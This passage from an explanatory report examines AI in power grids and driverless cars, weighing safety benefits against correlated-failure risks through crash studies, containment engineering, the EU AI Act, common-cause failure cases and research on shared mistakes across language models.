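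The same formula can reveal dangers as well as save money, because it sometimes lowers a rating. At 45°C, each line can carry only 100 × √(30/40), or about 87 MW. If a fault occurred while the city was using 180 MW, the remaining lines would have to carry 90 MW each, slightly too much. An operator who trusted the fixed rating would wrongly think the grid could survive the fault.

This arithmetic doesn't need AI, but the wind is hard to estimate. It often matters more than temperature, and it varies along a line that may run for a hundred kilometres through hills and forest. The hottest stretch sets the limit for the whole line. Machine learning can estimate conditions on stretches without sensors and forecast the rating for the hours ahead, when operators have to decide which power stations to run. If the model overestimates the wind in one sheltered valley, the line there may sag too low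 while the load looks safe to operators. Better ratings also add little capacity on long lines that reach a voltage or stability limit before they get too hot.

According to the trade publication Enlit World, the IEA's estimate of 175,000 MW covers both remote sensors and AI-based management. Sensors and conventional formulas alone would probably provide some of that capacity.

### Results from equipment in use

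Several grid operators already use AI forecasts. The IEA reports that RTE in France and Elia in Belgium use them to assess imbalances between supply and demand in real time, and that AI significantly improved the British grid operator's solar forecasts for up to eight hours ahead. It also cites Google DeepMind's finding that forecasting raised the financial value of wind power by as much as 20%. That figure comes from the system's developer and depends heavily on how the power was forecast or sold before.

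In a more direct test, AI adjusted a data centre's electricity use. According to Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management*, the centre shed 30% of its load in roughly 30 seconds during a simulated emergency. It also kept its consumption down for up to ten hours on request, and responded to the jumps in demand at half-time in big football matches. At that rate, a data centre drawing about 135 MW could cut 40 MW in half a minute, enough to have stopped the earlier cascade, without any household losing power.

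The trial produced a real response to a simulated emergency. Succeeding in a planned trial is much easier than responding to every real emergency for twenty years. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a paper by the American research institute EPRI with National Grid and two technology companies, similarly argues that planners can count on flexible demand only if it is repeatable, enforceable and verifiable.

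Enlit World, citing the IEA, reports that AI can shorten outages by 30–50% by quickly pinpointing faults. This would mostly help with ordinary local failures, in which crews spend much of their time looking for the damage. After a regional blackout, restarting power stations and reconnecting the grid in the right order usually takes longer than finding the original fault. Entergy Louisiana's record of 536 prevented outages also concerns local lines. Both figures are good evidence that AI can prevent or shorten small failures, but weak evidence about large ones.

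### Driverless cars and human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) measures road safety by comparing crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates. Waymo researchers conducted the peer-reviewed study, and the company supplied the mileage. The crash data came from reports that US regulators require companies to file. For the human rates, the researchers used police crash records and state mileage data, matched to the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

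Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with a suspected serious injury or death, and with an airbag deployment. Among the 11 crash types studied, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87–99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more common.

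Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the figures work out to about 3, compared with 58 for human drivers, but deaths alone are still too rare to compare.

A fair comparison is hard because companies must report even small bumps, while many human drivers don't report even real crashes. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for its cars would be about three quarters instead of 82%.

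The IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, has checked Waymo's claim by a different method. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, where human drivers would have had about 200. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

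The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, though that figure is based on few miles of driving. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco estimates cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo weights its benchmark for human drivers towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Driverless cars' injury figures look better partly because many of the cars carry no passengers who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved a car with no passenger. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. If the injury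 crash rate for driverless cars in the IIHS study increased in the same proportion as the rise from 28% to 44%, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81% to roughly 70%. This estimate is rough because the two studies selected crashes differently.

A second problem is that robotaxis drive empty miles to collect passengers, which private cars don't have to do. If a third of a robotaxi's miles were empty, a crash rate 68% lower per mile driven would be only 52% lower per mile with a passenger, though that is still a large improvement.

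Other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. About half of the injury crashes in Waymo's count are front-to-rear collisions, and Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. The gap is even larger in insurance claims, which depend on legal responsibility. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population. The advantage doesn't come merely from comparing new cars with old ones, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent cars with driver-assistance features.

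These results apply to one company, mostly on city streets. Other operators do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Crash rates also leave out fleet-wide stoppages, in which many cars halt at once and block the streets.

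### What refusing AI would cost

If driverless cars prevent injuries, keeping them off the road allows those injuries to happen. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. EVwire reports the company's estimate that, at that scale, the fleet prevents one serious crash about every eight days and 13 injury crashes a week. By that estimate, banning the fleet for a year would cause about 45 more serious crashes and nearly 700 more injury crashes. This assumes that people would otherwise drive the same distance themselves. Some would take a bus or stay at home, and the miles the cars drive without passengers would disappear, so the true numbers are probably lower, though very unlikely to be zero.

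A similar argument applies to power grids. A worn transformer can leave a neighbourhood without electricity if nobody replaces it. CSIS argues that predicting spikes in demand hours or days ahead lets operators schedule reserves and avoid the stress that can lead to rolling blackouts, in which they cut off one area after another to keep the rest of the grid running. In the cold-week example, an operator without AI has 5,000 MW spare and would have to cut off customers if it suddenly lost 6,000 MW of generation. With load reduction, it would have 10,700 MW spare and could keep the heating on. People can die when heating fails in such weather, so on this view a larger reserve saves lives as well as money.

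AI can also prevent human errors. IIHS president David Harkey attributes part of the difference in crash rates to human drivers who are impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Control-room staff get tired too, but there is no comparable count of the mistakes AI has prevented or caused there.

The loss from refusing AI is therefore well measured for road injuries, partly measured for local outages, and mostly modelled or forecast for grid-wide reserves and savings. For grids, the loss is only the difference between what AI achieves and what the next-best measure would, because insulation, ordinary thermostats and a few more generators can also increase reserves.

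Power grids can get many of the benefits of AI without the features that make large accidents more likely. A maintenance model can warn of a failing transformer without controlling anything, and neighbouring utilities can buy different models. Driverless cars are a harder case because some of their advantage may come from the software they share. After one car makes a mistake, engineers can send every car an update that corrects it, but a bad update can also spread to all of them.

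## The case that familiar engineering and rules can keep accidents small

If a company tries an update on fifty driverless cars for a week before sending it to the whole fleet, it will probably confine a serious fault to those fifty. Engineers have many such methods, most of them older than AI. Power stations have always broken down without warning, and grids keep running because operators plan for it. People who hold this view see AI as one more unreliable component. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and ordinary safeguards to contain the faults that remain.

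### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. AI methods can improve quickly, but before an organisation can use them, someone has to build a product, and the organisation has to change its procedures and retrain its staff. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, because owners first had to redesign the whole production line.

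Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. A maintenance model for transformers could fail the same way if its training data included repair orders. Such faults are hard to find in complex models, which gives operators a reason to keep simpler ones.

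The essay's evidence for slow adoption is a list of about 50 uses of prediction, most of which still rely on decades-old statistical methods. But those uses concern decisions about people, such as who is likely to commit a crime, so they are only indirect evidence about power grids. The record on grids is mixed. No known operator lets AI run a transmission network, which fits the essay's argument. But California's grid operator took its outage assistant from pilot to production in about a year, so advisory tools can be adopted quickly.

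Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that build and deploy AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think market forces often provide enough incentive and that regulation should fill the gaps. In their account of driverless cars, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell a unit with a lax safety culture. This is a small sample, and car crashes are easy to trace to a company. They admit that market forces worked much less well for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. Blackouts are probably somewhere in between, since investigators can usually find the cause but may need months.

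Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge in the essay that a company might be so large that its failure would do enormous damage before the market could punish it. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. They reply that such concentration is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they recommend decentralisation, so they would probably also object to one controller for ten regions. Their optimism about accidents depends on no supplier becoming that dominant, an assumption that people who fear larger accidents dispute.

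They also argue that an AI system must perform well in less critical work before anyone trusts it with dangerous decisions. This should catch frequent faults. But a fault that appears only in an ice storm could go unnoticed through years of good service, and each good year would make operators more willing to extend the system's role. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, objects more broadly that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies.

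### High-reliability organisations

The main answer to Perrow's claim that some systems are bound to have accidents comes from researchers who studied organisations that rarely have them. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began observing air traffic controllers and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier is about as complex and tightly coupled as a workplace can be. Aircraft land at short intervals on a moving deck, among fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and new to the job.

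The researchers found that crews trained constantly, treated small mistakes as warnings, and had several people watch each landing. Orders followed rank in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This partly resolves Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, because the same organisation switched between the two. A control room could apply similar practices to AI. Staff would investigate every faulty outage request that the software missed, even if it did no harm, and any operator could switch the software off without asking a manager.

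Perrow and his supporters accept that these organisations have good records but doubt that others can match them. A navy can afford constant training, whereas a utility that bought AI to save on staff is under pressure to train less. The records are also less reassuring than they look, because researchers chose the organisations for their success. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons and found a series of near-accidents, from which the organisations involved often failed to learn.

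*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, applies Perrow's theory to AI and notes that the theory concerns systems that run for long enough. How long that is depends on the chance of an accident each year. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a century, this is 63% if p is 1 in 100, but only about 10% if p is 1 in 1,000. Good organisation can therefore greatly reduce the chance of an accident, though never to zero.

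Containment limits how much damage a failure does, so it is useful even if Perrow is right that prevention will always miss some failures.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend applying to AI the computer security principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. On a grid, an AI controller might be allowed to raise or lower a power station's output by up to 100 MW, but not to open a transmission line. One wrong command could then change the station's output by no more than 100 MW.

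The right limit on a controller's range depends on how many copies of it exist. Suppose a grid can survive the sudden loss of 1,000 MW. One controller with a range of 100 MW cannot bring it down, but twenty copies making the same mistake could remove 2,000 MW. If n controllers might share a flaw and the grid can survive losing R, each should have a range of at most R ÷ n, which here is 50 MW. An operator that knows only about its own controller cannot do this calculation. In an extreme case, the European heating and cooling devices described earlier each control about 1.3 kW but together control 2,000 MW.

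Limits on what an AI system can do without human approval cost money whenever the best action lies outside them. If the cheapest response to a windy afternoon is to turn a power station down by 300 MW, a 50 MW limit lets the system make a sixth of that cut, and a person has to approve the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the strictest limit, requiring approval for every action, would last, because it removes most of the benefit of automation. They think people would either start approving everything or lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer monitoring that alerts a person when the system leaves its expected range, and actions that people can reverse.

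Independent hard-wired protection works even if every command from the AI is wrong. A relay with its own sensor and a fixed limit disconnects a line that carries too much power, and the AI cannot change the limit. Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 years, and the relay fails to respond one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they will happen together about once in 100,000 years. The relay therefore needs separate inputs as well as separate wiring. If it shared a sensor with the AI, and faults in that sensor caused one in ten dangerous commands and also stopped the relay from responding, both would fail together about once in 1,000 years.

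Relays mainly protect equipment. When one disconnects a line, customers may still lose power, and a cascade may begin. Relays limit accidents mostly by shortening them, since operators can reconnect an undamaged line in minutes or hours, whereas a burnt-out transformer may take more than a year to replace. Apart from the price of the hardware, the drawback is lost capacity. In the earlier example of weather-based ratings, each line could carry 122 MW on a cool day, but a relay fixed at 100 MW would make the extra 22 MW unusable.

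### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Engineers can design a grid to split into sections, or islands, each with enough power stations to run alone. When a cascade of failures starts, circuit breakers at the borders between islands open and stop it from spreading. The main cost is reserve capacity. Suppose each of ten regions has one 1,000 MW power station that might fail. While the regions are connected, they can share 1,000 MW of reserve, because two failures at once are unlikely. If every region must be ready to run alone at any moment without cutting off customers, each needs its own 1,000 MW, or 10,000 MW in all. At an assumed $50 a year per kilowatt, the extra 9,000 MW would cost $450 million a year.

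It is cheaper to keep the regions connected on ordinary days and accept that, once isolated, a region short of power will have to cut off some customers. Isolation can also do harm. Texas has only weak links to the rest of the American grid, which protect it from its neighbours' failures but meant it could import very little power when its power stations froze in February 2021. Splitting the grid also doesn't fix a flaw that every section shares, so ten isolated regions with the same faulty controller can all lose power even if the breakers between them work.

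Staged rollout deals with that kind of flaw. The supplier installs a new version in one region, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. The chance of finding a flaw during the trial depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur. If they occur at random, once every T days on average, the chance that a trial of d days reveals the flaw is 1 − e^(−d/T).

| How often conditions trigger the flaw | Chance that a 60-day trial in one region reveals it |
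|---|---|
| Once a week | Over 99.9% |
| Once a month | 86% |
| Once a year | 15% |
| Once in ten years | 1.6% |

A staged rollout protects very well against a mistyped setting but hardly at all against a model that misjudges rare weather. Regions that have to wait for the update also miss out on its savings. If the update saves each region $10,000 a day, holding it back from nine regions for 60 days costs $5.4 million. Staging also delays repairs, which is a problem when the old version has a dangerous fault.

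Using different suppliers also limits the damage from rare flaws, provided the products really differ. Suppose two suppliers each serve five of the ten regions, and each controller still has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all ten regions fail in the same year drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But five regions fail about once in 50 years, and the average number of regional failures stays the same. Operators also get smaller discounts, need two sets of training and spare parts, and have to do more work to make the products exchange data. Each supplier has less income to spend on testing. If both suppliers have built on the same underlying model, using two may add very little protection, so it is important to test how similarly AI systems fail.

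### Running the network without the AI

The last measure is a fallback to manual control or older software, which staff rehearse to keep up their skills. An operator could switch the AI off for one day a month and lose about 3% of the savings it brings. If the AI saves $100,000 a day, that comes to $1.2 million a year, plus the wages of staff whom the AI would otherwise have replaced.

An operator who wants to be able to return to the old forecasting method at any moment also gives up much of the saving from AI. In the earlier example of a demand forecast, AI allowed an operator to cut its reserve from 1,000 MW to 500 MW. The old method still needs 1,000 MW, so the operator has to keep the larger reserve available.

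A manual fallback also works only if staff have time to use it. They can replace a failed day-ahead forecast within hours, but they cannot take over from a controller that does damage in two seconds. That controller needs an automatic fallback, such as a fixed formula that takes control when the AI's output leaves a safe range. Fallbacks can also depend on shared resources. If ten regions share one contract for emergency specialists, the team can help any one region but not all ten on the same night.

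### The European Union's AI Act

Operators may not pay for these measures voluntarily, because much of the damage from a large blackout falls on other people. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt to require some of them. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, document the design and make human oversight possible.

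No infrastructure operator or supplier has to meet these duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so a delay in writing the technical standards would not postpone them again.

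McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that starts using a high-risk controller before the December 2027 cutoff and makes no significant design changes could run it for decades without meeting the new duties.

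The amended definition of a safety component covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure endangers people or property. AI used only for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could cover a lot of the AI on a power grid, because software that saves money by running the grid closer to its limits may endanger people when it is wrong.

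An older explanation in the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, suggests the opposite. It says safety components protect infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description, but a controller that the grid cannot run without does not seem to, though its failure would do far more harm. The new definition probably covers such a controller, but regulators have yet to settle the matter.

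The European Commission has published draft guidelines, which date from May, before the amendment. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. In the examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, AI is high-risk if it adjusts traffic lights or detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. Demand forecasts and tools that warn a control centre of a coming outage are not high-risk, because the grid has other safeguards.

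One example is AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead staff and electricity traders and affect grid stability, but it does not class the system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. That may be reasonable for one forecaster among many, but it is much harder to defend if most of a continent's operators buy the same forecast.

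The draft has a similar gap for small operators. According to McCann FitzGerald, the critical-infrastructure category covers AI only if a government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. One small utility can fail without much harm to the country, but fifty with the same controller could together lose as much power as one large utility. Even then, the software might not be classed as high-risk at any of them.

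One advantage of the Act for shared systems is that most of its duties fall on the supplier, so a flaw found in one assessment can lead to a repair for every customer. But whether a system counts as a safety component does not depend on how many operators rely on it.

### Guidance, grid standards and reporting

The most detailed official advice is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It contains several of the containment measures described above. The agencies advise operators to:

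- check first whether an established technology would do the job
- test AI away from the live network, then with realistic hardware, before using it in production
- limit its direct control of equipment without a person involved
- set thresholds at which older automation or manual control takes over
- keep staff able to check the AI against other instruments, or their own senses

They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

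The agencies recognise that AI can make cascades more likely by coupling actions more tightly, but they address their advice to each owner or operator separately. The closest they come to addressing shared suppliers is to recommend that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If a supplier warned all its customers after a fault at one of them, the warning could protect the rest. However, nobody has the task of finding out how many customers each supplier has. The agencies' fictional example of an AI that predicts failures in an industrial generator is similarly narrow. It lists only the risk of replacing equipment too early. Missing a generator that is about to fail is more dangerous, especially if the same model makes this mistake at many power stations.

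Grid reliability standards cover the whole network. In North America, NERC's standards are mandatory, and regulators can fine companies that break them. They mostly specify results rather than methods. The N-1 rule, for example, requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single major component, whatever software the operator uses, so an operator is still responsible for a violation caused by its AI. Other standards require trained operators, backup for control centres and plans for restarting the grid after a blackout. These standards are the strongest legal support for the view that AI needs few special rules.

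However, the N-1 rule covers the loss of equipment, not software. NERC's main planning standard includes some extreme events with a common cause, such as nuclear plants shutting down because others of similar design have a problem. Planners must study these events, but the grid doesn't have to withstand them. Planners could usefully study control software in the same way, by asking what would happen if every control room using a certain supplier's product got a bad forecast on the same evening. They would first need to know which control rooms use it.

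RAND has proposed test sandboxes and mandatory reporting, which could help. A sandbox is a controlled setting for trying out AI under supervision. The amended AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, though countries may share them. Testing one product at a time would mostly reveal that product's own faults, so a sandbox would reveal more if it connected several operators' systems and gave them all the same bad data.

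Reporting is better suited to finding shared suppliers. New York has ordered utilities to list all their AI systems. If the lists name the supplier and version, a regulator could already use them to find that, say, eight companies depend on one product. The regulator could then use the R ÷ n calculation, which none of the companies can do alone, to set limits for all eight. An inventory is also cheap compared with extra reserves or a second supplier.

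### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

In February 2026 Gartner, a business research firm, predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its example is a model that mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off customers across whole regions or even countries. Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method. It also doesn't define a shutdown, so people could disagree about whether an hour without trains in one country would fulfill the prediction.

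Conventional software and human operators still balance supply and demand on most large grids, so the example is wrong, or at least premature, in assuming that power networks already rely on AI to do this in real time. A model could cut off whole regions by 2028 only if operators gave it far more authority than they have so far, and did so faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Another criticism is that the forecast attributes older failures of governance to AI. The criticism is largely right about the causes. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, and any of these could disable a network that used no AI. The remedies are also old, such as testing changes on a copy of the system and being able to undo them. But Voster also argues that even developers cannot always predict how a small change in settings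 will affect a complex model. If so, AI makes these failures harder to catch in review, and operators need to rely more on staged rollout and fixed limits.

Gartner's main recommendation is a secure override, or "kill switch", that only authorised operators can use. An override is worth having, but its value depends on what takes over when the AI is switched off. If the AI is balancing the grid and nobody has kept the older software running, switching the AI off could cause the shutdown the override was meant to prevent.

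## Whether AI systems fail together

A backup or a second supplier protects a network only if the two systems seldom fail at the same time. People who expect AI to cause much larger accidents assume that AI systems will often fail together because they share flaws. Reliability engineers have a formula for how much this matters, and there are well-documented cases in ordinary software. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how similar AI models' mistakes are, but none of the models they measured was running a power grid or a railway.

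### The beta factor

Suppose a control room has a main controller and a backup, and each fails on a given day with probability p. If they fail independently, both fail on the same day with probability p². The beta-factor model drops that assumption. It supposes that a fraction β of each system's failures has a cause that disables both, while the rest affect one system alone. The probability that both fail is then about

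βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.001, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both systems fail on a given day |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 (always together) | 1 in 1,000 |

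With a β of 0.1, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would if the two systems failed independently, but only a tenth as often as one system without a backup. If each system became ten times as reliable and β stayed the same, the pair would become ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times it would gain if failures were independent.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes this model in its handbook on assessing reactor risks. For its own calculations it uses a more detailed model, which estimates separately how often two, three or more parts fail together. It can do this because it has data on 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021. Only about 10% of them involved similar components in different reactor units. This suggests that a common design causes fewer joint failures when the parts are in different places, which is mildly reassuring about shared equipment.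 But it may not apply to software, because copies of a program stay identical until someone changes one, while pumps wear out at different rates.

The handbook also warns that equipment from different manufacturers does not necessarily differ in design. Different designs can also share a part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed on both electric and steam-driven pumps. Two AI controllers from different companies could have a similar weakness if they relied on the same weather feed.

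### Two failures of ordinary software

On 28 August 2023, Britain's air traffic control service received a transatlantic flight plan. The route included two waypoints, or named positions, that were in different places but had the same name. The software that processes flight plans could not interpret the British part of the route, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds, but when it took over, it applied the same logic to the same flight plan and shut down too. NATS, the company that provides the service, found that the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

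The separate hardware made it unlikely that a power cut or a broken server would disable both systems, but it did not protect against software faults, for which β was effectively 1. A single value of β for the whole system would have hidden this difference.

Testing would probably not have found the fault. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans in nearly five years without causing a delay. If a flight plan that triggers the fault turns up about once in five years, the formula for staged rollouts gives a 60-day trial about a 3% chance of revealing it.

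The fallback kept people safe but could not handle normal traffic. Another system held four hours of flight data, and staff typed in new plans by hand. The automatic system handles more than 800 plans an hour at busy times, but controllers had to limit traffic to 360 flights an hour, then to 60 and finally to 30, as the stored data aged and ran out. Engineers restored automatic processing after about six hours. NATS reports no safety incidents. About three quarters of the planned flights operated, but airlines needed the rest of the week to clear the backlog of passengers.

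In the second case, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new rules for detecting attacks to Windows computers that run its software. One rule used a 21st item of input, but the program that read the rules received only 20, and computers crashed when it tried to read the missing item. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to a version of the software released in February. Tests had missed it because their rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's tool for checking new rules also missed it, because the tool and the rules were both built on the false assumption that the program would receive all 21 items.

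Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet the update grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and cut people off from healthcare and banking, according to TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024). Microsoft attributed this disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by many organisations that run critical services. A supplier's share of the whole market can therefore greatly understate how much infrastructure depends on it.

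According to the time stamps in *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike released a corrected file 78 minutes after the faulty one. By then, some computers were crashing repeatedly before they could download the correction, and some had to be repaired by hand. It took ten days for the number of Windows machines running the software to return to about 99% of normal.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have contained this failure, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts. Using different systems also helped. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working.

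AI did not cause either failure. CrowdStrike's product contains machine-learning models, but the faulty file held conventional rules. The two cases show that copies of the same software can fail together when the same input or update reaches them at the same time, which can also happen to a fleet of robotaxis.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If the backup in Britain had used software written by a different team, it might have handled the flight plan. In this approach, called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares their outputs or follows the majority. By the 1980s the Airbus A310 had two versions of the program controlling parts of its wings, and Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the versions disagreed.

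The approach depends on separate teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

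The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared mistakes.

Their figures also make it possible to work out how much protection a second version gave. For an average pair of programs, the number of joint failures in a million tests was:

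| Pair | Joint failures |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the same program | About 700 |
| Two different programs, as observed | About 13 |
| Two different programs, if independent | About 0.4 |

On average, different programs failed together over 30 times as often as independence predicts, but less than one-fiftieth as often as identical copies. This corresponds to a β of roughly 0.02. Pairs varied widely. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs on which one from Virginia failed, while many other pairs never failed together. An operator who wants two different systems therefore has to test the particular pair.

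About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is in the middle and zero when it is at an end. Although the specification was clear, the geometry was easy to get wrong, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases.

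The experiment covered a single problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the one with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it was useless.

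Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are trying N-version programming again. But versions from one model could share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, and using several models helps only if they make different mistakes.

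### Shared mistakes in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes by comparing the wrong answers of more than 350 of them. Most of the data came from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

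Choosing another supplier made little difference. Among models of similar accuracy, two from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and about 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two operators who each choose the best model available may therefore end up with similar weaknesses. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

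These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of β. Two pairs of models could each agree on 60% of their joint errors even if one pair erred together on 1% of questions and the other on 10%.

A simulation of hiring in the same study comes closer to measuring joint failure. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

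Forecasting is more like the work AI does for grids. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the prediction website Metaculus, and asked for the probability of a yes. Spiro defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between each pair of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

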